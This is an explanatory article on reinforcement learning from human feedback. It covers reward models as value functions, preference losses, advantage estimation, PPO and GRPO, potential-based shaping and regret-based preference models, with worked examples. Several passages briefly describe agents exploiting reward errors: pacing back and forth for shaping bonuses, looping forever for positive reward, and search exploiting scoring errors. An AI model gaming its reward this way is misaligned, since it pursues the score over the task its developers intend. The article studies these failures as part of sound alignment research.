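# Reward models as value functions: temporal coherence in reward modelling for reinforcement learning from human feedback

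## How reward models and value functions are used in training language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its responses. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A reward model normally scores a finished response. Reinforcement learning also uses value functions, which estimate the average final score an unfinished response will earn across its possible endings. Developers usually train the two as separate networks. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) argues that one network can serve as both, because a well-trained reward model's output partway through a response should equal the expected final score.

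### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual point of reference is InstructGPT, a family of models from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the team trained them in three steps. First, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labellers. Then the labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the comparisons are fairly noisy evidence of quality.

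A comparison only shows which of two responses someone preferred, and training needs a number for each. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, supplies the link. It gives each item a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If p = e^r, that probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice:

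−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.02 when the preferred response scores 4 points higher, and 4.02 when it scores 4 points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The OpenAI team therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

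The reward model is a language model with a new last layer, which outputs one number instead of a prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word). That layer could produce a number at every token, since the network builds an internal representation at each position from the text up to that point. Standard training uses only the number at the last token, usually a special end-of-sequence token.

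Policy training follows. The policy is the language model that the developers want to improve. It generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, a policy that maximises its score without restraint can exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref, and maximise the average of

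r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

So far a whole response has counted as one action with one reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, instead treat each token as an action. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the part of the response written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token to the prefix determines the next state, so the only randomness after the prompt comes from the policy's sampling. The reward is zero at every step until the end-of-sequence token, when the full R(x, y) is given. *From r to Q* (2024) uses the same construction and connects it to the Bradley-Terry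 model.

The value V(s) of a prefix s is the expected final reward when a specified policy, called the continuation policy, generates the rest of the text. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation given that the next token is a. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point.

In general an action value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever state comes next. Here the next state s′ is certain and the immediate reward is zero, so Q(s, a) = V(s′), and

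A(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s)

The advantage of a token is the change in value that it causes. The last token fits the same formula if the value of a finished response is simply its final reward. (A penalty charged token by token would add a small reward at each step; the example below leaves it out. It also leaves out discounting, the practice of giving later rewards less weight, which RLHF rarely uses.)

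In this example, the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?" and the policy has only four possible responses. Each phrase below counts as a single action, and the final rewards are invented.

| Response so far | Chance of the latest step | Value | Advantage of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8 | |
| "No" | 0.6 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3 | 3 − 1.8 = +1.2 |
| "No, it is 7 × 13", end | 0.75 | final reward 4 | 4 − 3 = +1 |
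| "No, it is 3 × 31", end | 0.25 | final reward 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| "Yes" | 0.4 | 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0 | 0 − 1.8 = −1.8 |
| "Yes", end | 0.5 | final reward −2 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| "Yes. Wait, 7 × 13, so no", end | 0.5 | final reward 2 | 2 − 0 = +2 |

The calculation starts from the final rewards and works backwards. At each fork, the advantages, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero, as in 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 0. Along any one response, the starting value plus the advantages equals the final reward, as in 1.8 + 1.2 + 1 = 4. The values are also specific to this policy. If the policy always corrected itself after "Yes", the value of "Yes" would rise from 0 to 2 and the value of the prompt from 1.8 to 2.6, even though the final rewards stayed the same.

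### Two ways to learn values

A real response has too many possible endings to list, so developers train a network to predict values from sampled ones. Monte Carlo learning minimises (V(s) − R)², which moves the prediction V(s) at every prefix s towards the response's final reward R. The average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean final reward from that prefix, which is the prefix's value.

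Temporal-difference learning instead minimises (V(s) − V(s′))², with V(s′) held fixed as the target. At the last token, the target is the real reward. Training a prediction towards a later prediction is called bootstrapping, and its advantage is less noisy targets. In the example, Monte Carlo targets for the bare prompt are 4, 0, −2 or 2, with a variance of 5.56. Once the later values are correct, temporal-difference targets are 3 or 0, with a variance of 2.16.

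Temporal-difference learning needs later predictions to be accurate because it uses them as targets for earlier ones. Suppose every prediction starts at 0 and the first sampled response, "No, it is 7 × 13", receives a reward of 4. Monte Carlo learning raises the predictions for both "No" and the prompt towards 4. Temporal-difference learning raises only the prediction for "No", since the target for the prompt is still the old prediction of 0. The effect of the reward therefore spreads back one step at a time, along with any error in a later prediction.

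### Proximal policy optimization and its critic

Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's weights to make each sampled token more or less probable, in proportion to a number that measures how good the token was. The final reward can serve as this number, but it is noisy because it mixes the effect of one token with the effects of all the others. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that using the advantage instead gives almost the lowest possible variance. The advantage is positive for better-than-average tokens, which become more probable, and negative for worse ones, which become less probable. However, the true advantages are unknown.

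Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the InstructGPT work, estimates them with a critic, a value model that learns alongside the policy. PPO also limits the size of each update. It computes the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the new policy and under the policy that generated the sample, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a good token gains nothing further once it has become 20 per cent more probable. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) puts it, clipping "removes the incentive" to move the ratio outside that interval.

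To turn the critic's predictions into advantages, PPO normally relies on generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed for simulated walking robots. It starts from the temporal-difference error at each step, δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where γ is the discount factor, and adds up the present and later errors with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

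With γ = 1, as is usual in RLHF, λ sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic's later predictions. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the next prediction. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(s_t).

Suppose the policy samples "No, it is 3 × 31" and the critic's values are exact. The two errors are +1.2 and −3. At λ = 0, the estimated advantage of "No" is +1.2, which is correct. At λ = 1, it is −1.8, because the estimate includes the −3 from the later mistake even though "No" was a sound first token. Over many samples, the λ = 1 estimate still averages +1.2, because most responses that begin with "No" end well.

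If the critic wrongly predicts 1 for "No" instead of 3, the estimate at λ = 0 is always 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and more sampling doesn't correct it. At λ = 1, the estimate for "No" doesn't depend on the wrong prediction. Schulman and colleagues state the general rule that a λ below 1 introduces bias only if the value function is inaccurate.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues give typical settings for language models: λ = 0.95, γ = 1, and a critic that shares the reward model's architecture, starts from its weights and is trained on sampled returns. When they enlarged the batch of prompts and computed the critic's values less often, the critic's loss fell too slowly for it to supply reliable advantages, and training became unstable.

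λ is harder to choose when responses are long. At λ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later keeps only 0.6 per cent of its weight in the estimate, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions in between. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends λ = 1 for training the critic when responses contain long chains of reasoning, and allows a smaller λ for the policy.

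### Doing without a critic

A critic adds compute and memory to training, and its estimates can be wrong. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the response is assigned that same advantage.

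If a group contains each of the four responses in the example once, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.24. Both steps of "No, it is 3 × 31" then receive an estimated advantage of −0.45, although the true advantage of "No" is +1.2. Both steps of "Yes. Wait, 7 × 13, so no" receive +0.45, so the update reinforces the wrong opening along with the correction. These errors largely average out over many groups, but they make the updates noisier. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate's quality depends on group size and on how much the rewards differ, and a group with identical rewards provides no training signal.

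GRPO has nonetheless become popular, particularly for training on reasoning problems, and the Manning edition of Lambert's book describes GAE as less central to modern language models than it was. The practical reason, according to Han and Hu, is that a value function over prefixes is often hard to learn. Yuan and colleagues still see more potential in PPO for complex tasks, since a critic can give feedback on individual tokens. Much of the practical interest in scoring prefixes comes from this trade-off, because a reward model that already produced good values would provide token-level feedback without a second large network.

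### Scores before the end

Some reward models produce scores at intermediate points in a response. An outcome reward model, in Lambert's usage, predicts at every token whether the finished solution will be correct. Developers train it on solutions with known results and copy the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, onto every token. A process reward model scores each step of a solution and is trained on labels for whether each step is correct.

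Outcome and process reward models can disagree. Suppose a response counts as correct if it ends by denying that 91 is prime. An ideal outcome reward model for the example policy would then output 0.8 for the prompt alone, 1 for "No" and 0.5 for "Yes". It would also output 1 for "No, it is 3 × 31", because the answer is right. A process reward model should mark the second step of that response as wrong, since 3 × 31 is 93.

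Comparisons among the four finished responses can determine the differences between their final scores, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no term for the score at "No" or at "Yes". A reward model could output 3 and 0 there, or −50 and 12, without changing the loss, as long as the final scores stayed the same. It is also not obvious which score would be right. "Yes" earns −2 as a complete answer, and it is an error as a step in an argument. Nikulkov's proposal would assign it 0, its value as a beginning from which this policy recovers half the time. The choice affects anyone who wants to use a reward model to score unfinished responses.

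## Theory: why preferences do not determine the reward at each step

The standard preference loss depends only on a reward model's score at the last token. Training also changes the scores at earlier tokens, but only because all positions share the same weights.

Another option is to give every step its own reward and compare the totals. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The reward model gave a reward to each moment, and the predicted probability that a person would prefer clip 1 was

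σ(Σr over clip 1 − Σr over clip 2)

The sums have no discounting, which amounts to assuming that viewers do not care when something good happens within a clip.

Applied to whole responses, this method produces a reward for every token, but the loss still depends only on the total. Suppose a three-token response wins against a response whose total is 0. The step rewards (0, 0, 2), (2, 0, 0) and (5, −4, 1) all add up to 2, so they all give a loss of 0.13, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer one over another. But in (0, 0, 2) the last token earns the whole reward, in (2, 0, 0) the first token does, and in (5, −4, 1) the middle token is a bad mistake.

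### What comparisons leave open

The rewards at each step can be changed less freely than a single response suggests, because responses share prefixes. If the reward for "No" changes, so does the total of every response that begins with "No". The changes that matter here leave all comparisons between responses to the same prompt unchanged.

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each prefix and is zero for every finished response. Such a function is known as a potential. Now add the change in potential to the reward for each step, where s is the prefix before the new token and s′ the prefix after it:

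r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a response, the potential of each intermediate prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

Σr′ = Σr + Φ(end) − Φ(prompt) = Σr − Φ(prompt)

Every response to the prompt shifts by the same amount, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same.

No other change to the step rewards has this property. Suppose a change shifts the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same constant c. Let D(s) be the sum of the changes from the prompt to prefix s, which has a single value because only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. The change at the step from s to s′ is then D(s′) − D(s). Since D equals c at every complete response, D − c is a potential that is zero at every ending and gives the same step changes. The comparisons therefore leave exactly one number free for the prompt and one for each unfinished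 prefix.

The table shows two potentials applied to the earlier example, in which a policy answers whether 91 is prime. Each cell gives the rewards for the two steps of a response.

| Response | Reward only at the end | Φ = the policy's values | Φ("No") = −50, Φ("Yes") = 12, Φ(prompt) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it is 7 × 13" | 0, 4 | 1.2, 1 | −50, 54 |
| "No, it is 3 × 31" | 0, 0 | 1.2, −3 | −50, 50 |
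| "Yes" | 0, −2 | −1.8, −2 | 12, −14 |
| "Yes. Wait, 7 × 13, so no" | 0, 2 | −1.8, 2 | 12, −10 |

The totals in the third column are all 1.8 lower than in the second, and those in the last column are the same as in the second. All three columns fit any set of preferences equally well. The third column contains the advantages calculated earlier, which are therefore one of many possible answers.

The same argument covers a reward model trained only at the last token. Nikulkov measures a token's contribution as the change in score it causes. These changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, whatever the scores in between. The scores of unfinished prefixes therefore serve as Φ. *From r to Q* proves the same invariance for text, provided that the compared responses start from the same prompt and end with the end-of-sequence token.

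Long before RLHF, reinforcement learning researchers used this transformation for shaping, which means adding rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Careless bonuses can create loopholes. For example, a robot that earns a point for each step towards a door, and loses nothing for stepping back, can collect points forever by walking back and forth. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other form guarantees this without further knowledge of the environment. The potential Φ can still affect how quickly a policy improves, because adding the bonus is equivalent to starting the learner with different estimates of its action values (*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, 2011).

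In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied how much of a reward function each kind of data can determine, even in unlimited amounts. They proved that comparisons between complete trajectories determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping and arbitrary changes to the rewards for steps that can never occur. Their potential must have the same value at every starting state because they allow comparisons between trajectories with different starts. Preference data for language models normally compare responses to the same prompt, so Φ(prompt) can differ between prompts.

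Comparisons between fragments of trajectories can remove the ambiguity. If a fragment stops early, the potential at its end does not have to be zero, so the shift no longer cancels. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible step. This requires a lot of data, including comparisons of single steps with empty fragments. It also requires the labellers' errors to follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, because the error rate shows how far apart two totals are. If labellers never made mistakes, their choices would show only which total was higher.

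### When the choice of potential matters

Skalse and colleagues also give a test for this kind of ambiguity, which is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Exact optimisation over whole responses passes the test because every policy's expected total reward shifts by −Φ(prompt) and the KL penalty does not change, so the best policy stays the best. Ambiguity in the intermediate scores does not affect training that uses only the final score.

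Discounting assigns different values to step rewards that have the same total. The step rewards (0, 0, 2), (2, 0, 0) and (5, −4, 1) all sum to 2, but with a discount factor of 0.9 they are worth 1.62, 2 and 2.21. Discounting can also reverse a preference: a response with rewards (1.8, 0, 0) has a lower total than one with (0, 0, 2), but a higher discounted total. The intermediate potentials cancel only if the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the return. In that case, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives, shaping changes the return of a T-step trajectory by γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses potential-based rewards for language agents, requires matching discounts and a final potential of zero. Fitting a reward model to preferences with undiscounted sums ensures cancellation only when the return also uses γ = 1.

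Generalized advantage estimation with λ below 1 depends on the potential whenever the critic is inaccurate. Suppose developers use the rewards in the last column of the table, and the critic predicts 0 everywhere. At λ = 0, the estimated advantage is −50 for "No" and +12 for "Yes", so the update favours the worse opening. Once the critic learns the exact values for these rewards, 53 for "No" and 1.8 for the prompt, the estimate for "No" becomes −50 + 53 − 1.8 = +1.2, which is correct. At λ = 1, the potential adds the same amount to every choice at a given prefix, which leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates much noisier.

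The potential matters more directly in search. Search methods extend several partial responses at once and drop those with the lowest running totals, so they compare prefixes with different potentials. With the rewards in the last column, a search that kept only one opening would keep "Yes", which can lead to a score of at most 2, and drop "No", which can lead to 4. With all the reward at the end, both openings have a total of 0, so the totals give no basis for choosing between them.

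Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, avoids this problem by adding a constraint. It treats β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) as the reward for token a. At every prefix, the next-token probabilities must add up to 1, which gives one equation for each number that the comparisons leave undetermined. According to *From r to Q*, the resulting potential is the optimal value function of the KL-penalised problem. In the example, with β = 1 and the policy as π_ref, "No" would receive +0.45 and "Yes" −1.94, compared with ordinary advantages of +1.2 and −1.8.

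Running totals of these rewards therefore rank prefixes by their prospects, at least if training has reached the optimum. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses such totals to decide which partial responses to extend. In *From r to Q*, keeping five candidates during search instead of one improved the win rate of a DPO-trained summariser by 10 to 15 per cent. Larger searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, so even with a well-chosen potential, the scores had errors that a larger search could exploit.

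Step rewards can also mislead when read as explanations, even if they fit the preferences perfectly. Those in the last column of the table do fit perfectly, but they include a large penalty for "No" in the response with the highest score. DPO's choice of step rewards is more sensible. *From r to Q* describes a summary of a post about a job offer, into which the researchers had inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job title. The token rewards picked out both errors, although the model had learned only from judgements of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't show how often token rewards identify errors correctly.

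### Do people judge reward or regret?

The derivation above assumes that people prefer the response or clip with the higher total reward. They may be judging something else, particularly when they see only part of an attempt. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. The resulting agent beat one trained on the game's own score with a standard method, probably because progress is a more helpful signal than rare successes.

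Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare two accounts of such judgements in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Under the partial-return model, which is the usual one, people compare the rewards collected within each segment. Under the regret model, they compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If each action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment is

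V\*(start) − [Σr + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the value of a state when an optimal policy acts from then on. The probability of preferring segment 1 is σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1).

Suppose a walker loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the walker has lost 2 points and must lose 2 more to get back. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of choices will favour the steps towards the goal.

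To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Players earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small number on each move, depending on the road surface and any coin or roadblock. Participants learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

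The regret model predicted these preferences better, with a test loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people actually made. The advantage is modest, and neither model predicts individual choices well. There is also more direct evidence that people considered more than the reward within a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to prefer the segment that led to a more valuable state.

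The choice of preference model also affected the learned policies. In 100 randomly generated grids, the researchers used each model to generate artificial preferences between three-step segments, then learned a reward function from those preferences with the same model. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size. With the human preferences, it helped most when data were scarce, and both models reached near-optimal performance on the largest datasets.

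For whole responses to a single prompt, the two models are identical. The responses start from the same state, so V\*(start) cancels, and they run to the end, so V\*(end) is zero, which leaves only the difference in total reward. The results from the delivery game therefore favour neither model for ordinary preference data on text. They would matter if labellers compared unfinished responses, or separate turns from the middle of different conversations.

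### When an advantage is mistaken for a reward

If people judge segments by regret, a reward model that assumes partial return will learn something other than the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine this mismatch in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The negative of a step's regret is its optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = r(s, s′) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

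The standard method fits a function whose sums predict the preferences. If the preferences are based on regret, this function approximates the optimal advantage function A\*, and developers then use it as if it were the reward r.

With an exact A\*, the mistake does little harm. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. A policy can therefore earn at most 0 in total from any state, which it does by always taking the best action. The optimal policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The formula also has the form of potential-based shaping with Φ = V\*, a potential that Ng and colleagues had recommended because it makes learning easy.

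In the example about 91, an optimal policy starts with "No" and finishes with 7 × 13. "No" therefore has an optimal advantage of 0, and "Yes" has −2 because the best score available after it is 2 instead of 4. The step to 3 × 31 has an advantage of −4. An agent that receives these advantages as rewards can choose well by looking only at the next reward.

A learned approximation of A\* may not have a maximum of exactly 0 in every state. If all segments in the data have the same length, adding a constant to every step changes no comparison, so the data cannot determine the overall level. In the walking task, if people judged by partial return, comparisons between two-step segments could not distinguish a penalty of 1 per step from a bonus of 1. With the bonus, the best policy would be never to reach the goal. An approximate A\* used as a reward can fail in the same way. If the agent can collect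 a positive total by going round a loop, it will do so forever. If every loop has a negative total, it will end the task even when it should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grids, using artificial preferences generated by the regret model. They compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward and planned ahead with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. The sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better in 73 of those, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal. Shifting the learned function so that its maximum was 0 in every state removed the differences.

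That shift could do harm if people judge by partial return, so the researchers do not recommend it. They suggest adding segments that continue past the end of the task, where every further step has a reward of 0, to give the model a fixed reference point. In 30 grids, adding these segments moved the maximum values closer to 0, but not all the way. In a separate test on 100 grids, agents learned faster from an approximate A\* than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact A\*.

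The loop problem does not carry over directly to text, because each new token makes the prefix longer, so the policy can never return to an earlier one. A related error can still occur if the reward model adds a positive constant to every token's reward, which would favor longer responses. Comparisons between complete responses of different lengths can reveal this constant because it adds more to the longer response, but comparisons between equal-length segments cannot.

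For language models, Knox and colleagues treat a whole reply as a single action and the human's next message as part of the environment. They ask whether the score for a reply already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation. If the score is an optimal advantage, it includes that effect, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is the right policy, but if it is a reward, the same procedure ignores later turns. The training code is identical under both interpretations, and neither determines how to divide the score among the tokens of a reply.

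Choosing what to show labellers thus involves a trade-off. Short segments give more information about where credit belongs, but it is less clear what people's judgements of them mean. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete trajectories for its simulated feedback for this reason. Summed reward is a more defensible model of preferences over complete trajectories, but the learner then has to infer which steps earned the reward.

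## Theory: the case for scoring a prefix by its expected final reward

Comparisons between finished responses leave one number undetermined for every unfinished prefix. Nikulkov proposes an equation for each of them:

r(prefix) = E[final score | prefix]

The right-hand side averages the final score over all possible continuations of the response. Under this condition, called temporal coherence, the potential is the continuation policy's value function, so the change in score at each token equals that token's advantage. For the policy that answers whether 91 is prime, the condition requires a score of 1.8 for the prompt, 3 for "No" and 0 for "Yes".

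Ideally, a prefix's score would be the expected true quality of the finished response. Nobody observes true quality, so Nikulkov uses the reward model's own final score and assumes that it is right on average. Coherence therefore adds no information about quality, and that information has to come from the preference data. A model that scored every text 0 would be perfectly coherent, and a coherent model that overrated long answers would also overrate every prefix that tends to lead to one.

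A standard reward model can meet the condition without any change to its architecture, because its output at each token already depends only on the text so far.

### Predicting the final score

Nikulkov adds two penalties to the preference loss. One, the Monte Carlo loss, is the squared gap between the score at each prefix and the final score of the same response. The paper's Lemma 1 proves that scoring each prefix by its expected final score minimises the average squared gap.

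To see why, fix a prefix. Let Z be the final score, m its mean over all continuations, and f the model's score for the prefix. Then

(Z − f)² = (Z − m)² + 2(Z − m)(m − f) + (m − f)²

Now average over the continuations. In the middle term, m − f is the same for every continuation and Z − m averages to zero, so the term disappears. This leaves

E[(Z − f)²] = E[(Z − m)²] + (m − f)²

The model can change only the last term, which is zero when f = m. After "Yes", for example, the final score is −2 or 2 with equal probability. Predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 4, while predicting 1 gives 5, which is 4 + 1².

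Responses vary in length, so the lemma applies only to those that have not ended by the given token. This restriction does not change the mean, because the prefix shows whether a response has ended.

The result depends on the loss. Minimising the absolute error would give the median, which is 4 for "No", while the mean is 3. If the final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, cross-entropy loss also gives the mean, which is then the probability of success. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Knowing When to Quit* for training at every token before the end, provided that the network can represent the true probabilities.

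### Predicting the next score

Nikulkov's other penalty squares the gap between neighbouring scores. Lemma 2 describes an idealised version that works backwards from the final score at the end of a response. One token earlier, it picks the score that minimises the expected squared gap to the final score. By the argument above, that is the expected final score. It then holds those scores fixed and repeats the step one token further back, until it reaches the prompt.

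Every score is now the expected value of the next one, so the scores form a martingale. Each also equals the expected final score, because an average of averages, weighted by their probabilities, is the overall average. In the example, averaging the four final scores directly gives the prompt the same value as working backwards did: 0.45 × 4 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = 1.8.

A martingale has no predictable trend, but it can jump. Its successive changes are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the final score. In the example, the squared change averages 2.16 at the first step and 3.4 at the second, which add up to the final score's variance of 5.56. Coherent scores must change whenever a token gives information about the outcome, so they cannot be smooth everywhere.

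This becomes a problem if the optimiser adjusts all the scores at once to minimise the total squared change. Each intermediate score then appears in two gaps, one with the score before it and one with the score after it. With X_t for the score after t tokens, setting the derivative to zero gives

X_t = (X_{t−1} + E[X_{t+1} | prefix]) / 2

The solution is halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. If the final scores stay fixed, "No" gets 2.4 instead of 3, and "Yes" gets 0.9 instead of 0. The total squared change averages 4.48, below the 5.56 for the correct values, so minimising it gives the wrong scores.

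In longer responses, joint minimisation spreads credit over tokens that had no effect on the final score. Suppose the first of ten tokens decides whether the final score will be 4 or 0, with equal probability, and the other nine are filler. The correct scores for a successful response start at 2 and jump to 4 at the first token. Joint minimisation instead makes the scores rise in a straight line from 2 to 4, which credits each token with 0.2.

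Nikulkov avoids this with a stop-gradient, which makes the optimiser treat the later score as a constant. The penalty on each gap then changes only the earlier score, which settles when it equals the expected next score. The penalty on the gap to the final score also has a stop-gradient. Without it, the optimiser could also shrink the gap by moving the final score towards earlier, less informed predictions.

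Lemma 2 still does not describe real training exactly. It assumes the scores are fitted one position at a time, starting from the end, whereas real training updates them all together through shared weights, so the targets keep changing.

### What the proofs assume

Both lemmas allow the score at each prefix to be any number. A real network uses the same weights for every prefix, so if it represents two prefixes identically, it gives them the same score. If a network represented "No" and "Yes" identically, the best score it could give both would be 1.8.

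Too much flexibility is also a problem when data are limited. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that preference datasets typically contain only one or a few complete responses for each prefix. If "Yes" appeared once in the data and that response ended with a score of 2, a model that treated every prefix separately would learn 2 for "Yes", not 0. It would assign each response's final score to all its tokens and have zero error on the training data. The network learns the expectation only if it pools outcomes across similar prefixes. The lemmas do not establish how well a given network does this.

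The training data also determine which policy's continuations are averaged. In offline training, Nikulkov notes, the continuation policy is whatever produced the training responses, and the policy being trained moves away from it during reinforcement learning. Suppose half the responses come from the example policy and half from a more careful one that starts with "Yes" equally often but always corrects itself. The coherent score for "Yes" is then 1, which is wrong for both policies, since the correct value is 0 for the first and 2 for the second.

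Rashid and colleagues see this dependence as a flaw in principle. They argue that because developers want to improve the reference model, it makes no sense to guide the improvement with values that depend on it. The objection is strongest when a fixed score guides a very different policy. It is weaker against an ordinary critic, because developers keep retraining the critic as the policy changes, and the advantage under the current policy is the right quantity for a small improvement to that policy.

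For the same reason, a set of scored responses cannot determine the values for every continuation policy. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) describes the usual sequence of training a reward model and then a value model as "informationally equivalent" to pretraining the value model, but this can be true only for a fixed continuation policy.

Davidov and colleagues include the KL penalty in their value function and apply it at the end-of-sequence token. A coherent reward model predicts only its own final score, so if developers subtract the penalty from the reward, the model's predictions will be too high for any prefix whose continuations have a large penalty.

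### Expected outcome, quality and cause

Nikulkov cautions that a prefix's expected final reward is not its "intrinsic prefix quality". Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10 per cent of the time, and 12 per cent of the time after a flawless first step. On an easier problem, it makes an arithmetic slip but corrects such slips nine times out of ten. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the flawless step has a value of 0.12 and the slip has a value of 0.9.

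Researchers use the name "process reward model" for models that estimate either quantity. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the solution up to and including that step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as the correctness of the step itself and mentions the other usage in a footnote. A score that is ideal under one definition can be badly wrong under the other, so a model that does poorly on a test of step correctness may still predict outcomes well.

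Some decisions depend only on the outcome. Davidov and colleagues study when a model should abandon an answer, either to save computation or to hand the question to someone else. A correct intermediate result is no reason to continue if the model is likely to get the final answer wrong. They assign a fixed reward to abandoning an answer and stop when the expected reward from continuing falls below it. They prove that if the expected rewards are known exactly, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing.

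They also tested the rule with values from a small network that reads the language model's internal activations. The Phi-3 model answered 16 per cent of a set of olympiad problems correctly. When the rule abandoned 90 per cent of attempts, 64 per cent of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34 per cent for the other methods. A learned estimate of the expected outcome can therefore be useful even if it is inexact.

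A change in a coherent score does not prove that a token caused the outcome. Suppose two authors wrote equal shares of the training data, and their responses have average final scores of 3 and 1, whatever the first word is. The better author starts with "Certainly" 80 per cent of the time, and the other author 20 per cent. Before the first word, the coherent score is 2. After "Certainly", it is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The score rises by 0.6 because the better author is now more likely to be the one writing, and a policy that learned to say "Certainly" would not improve its final score.

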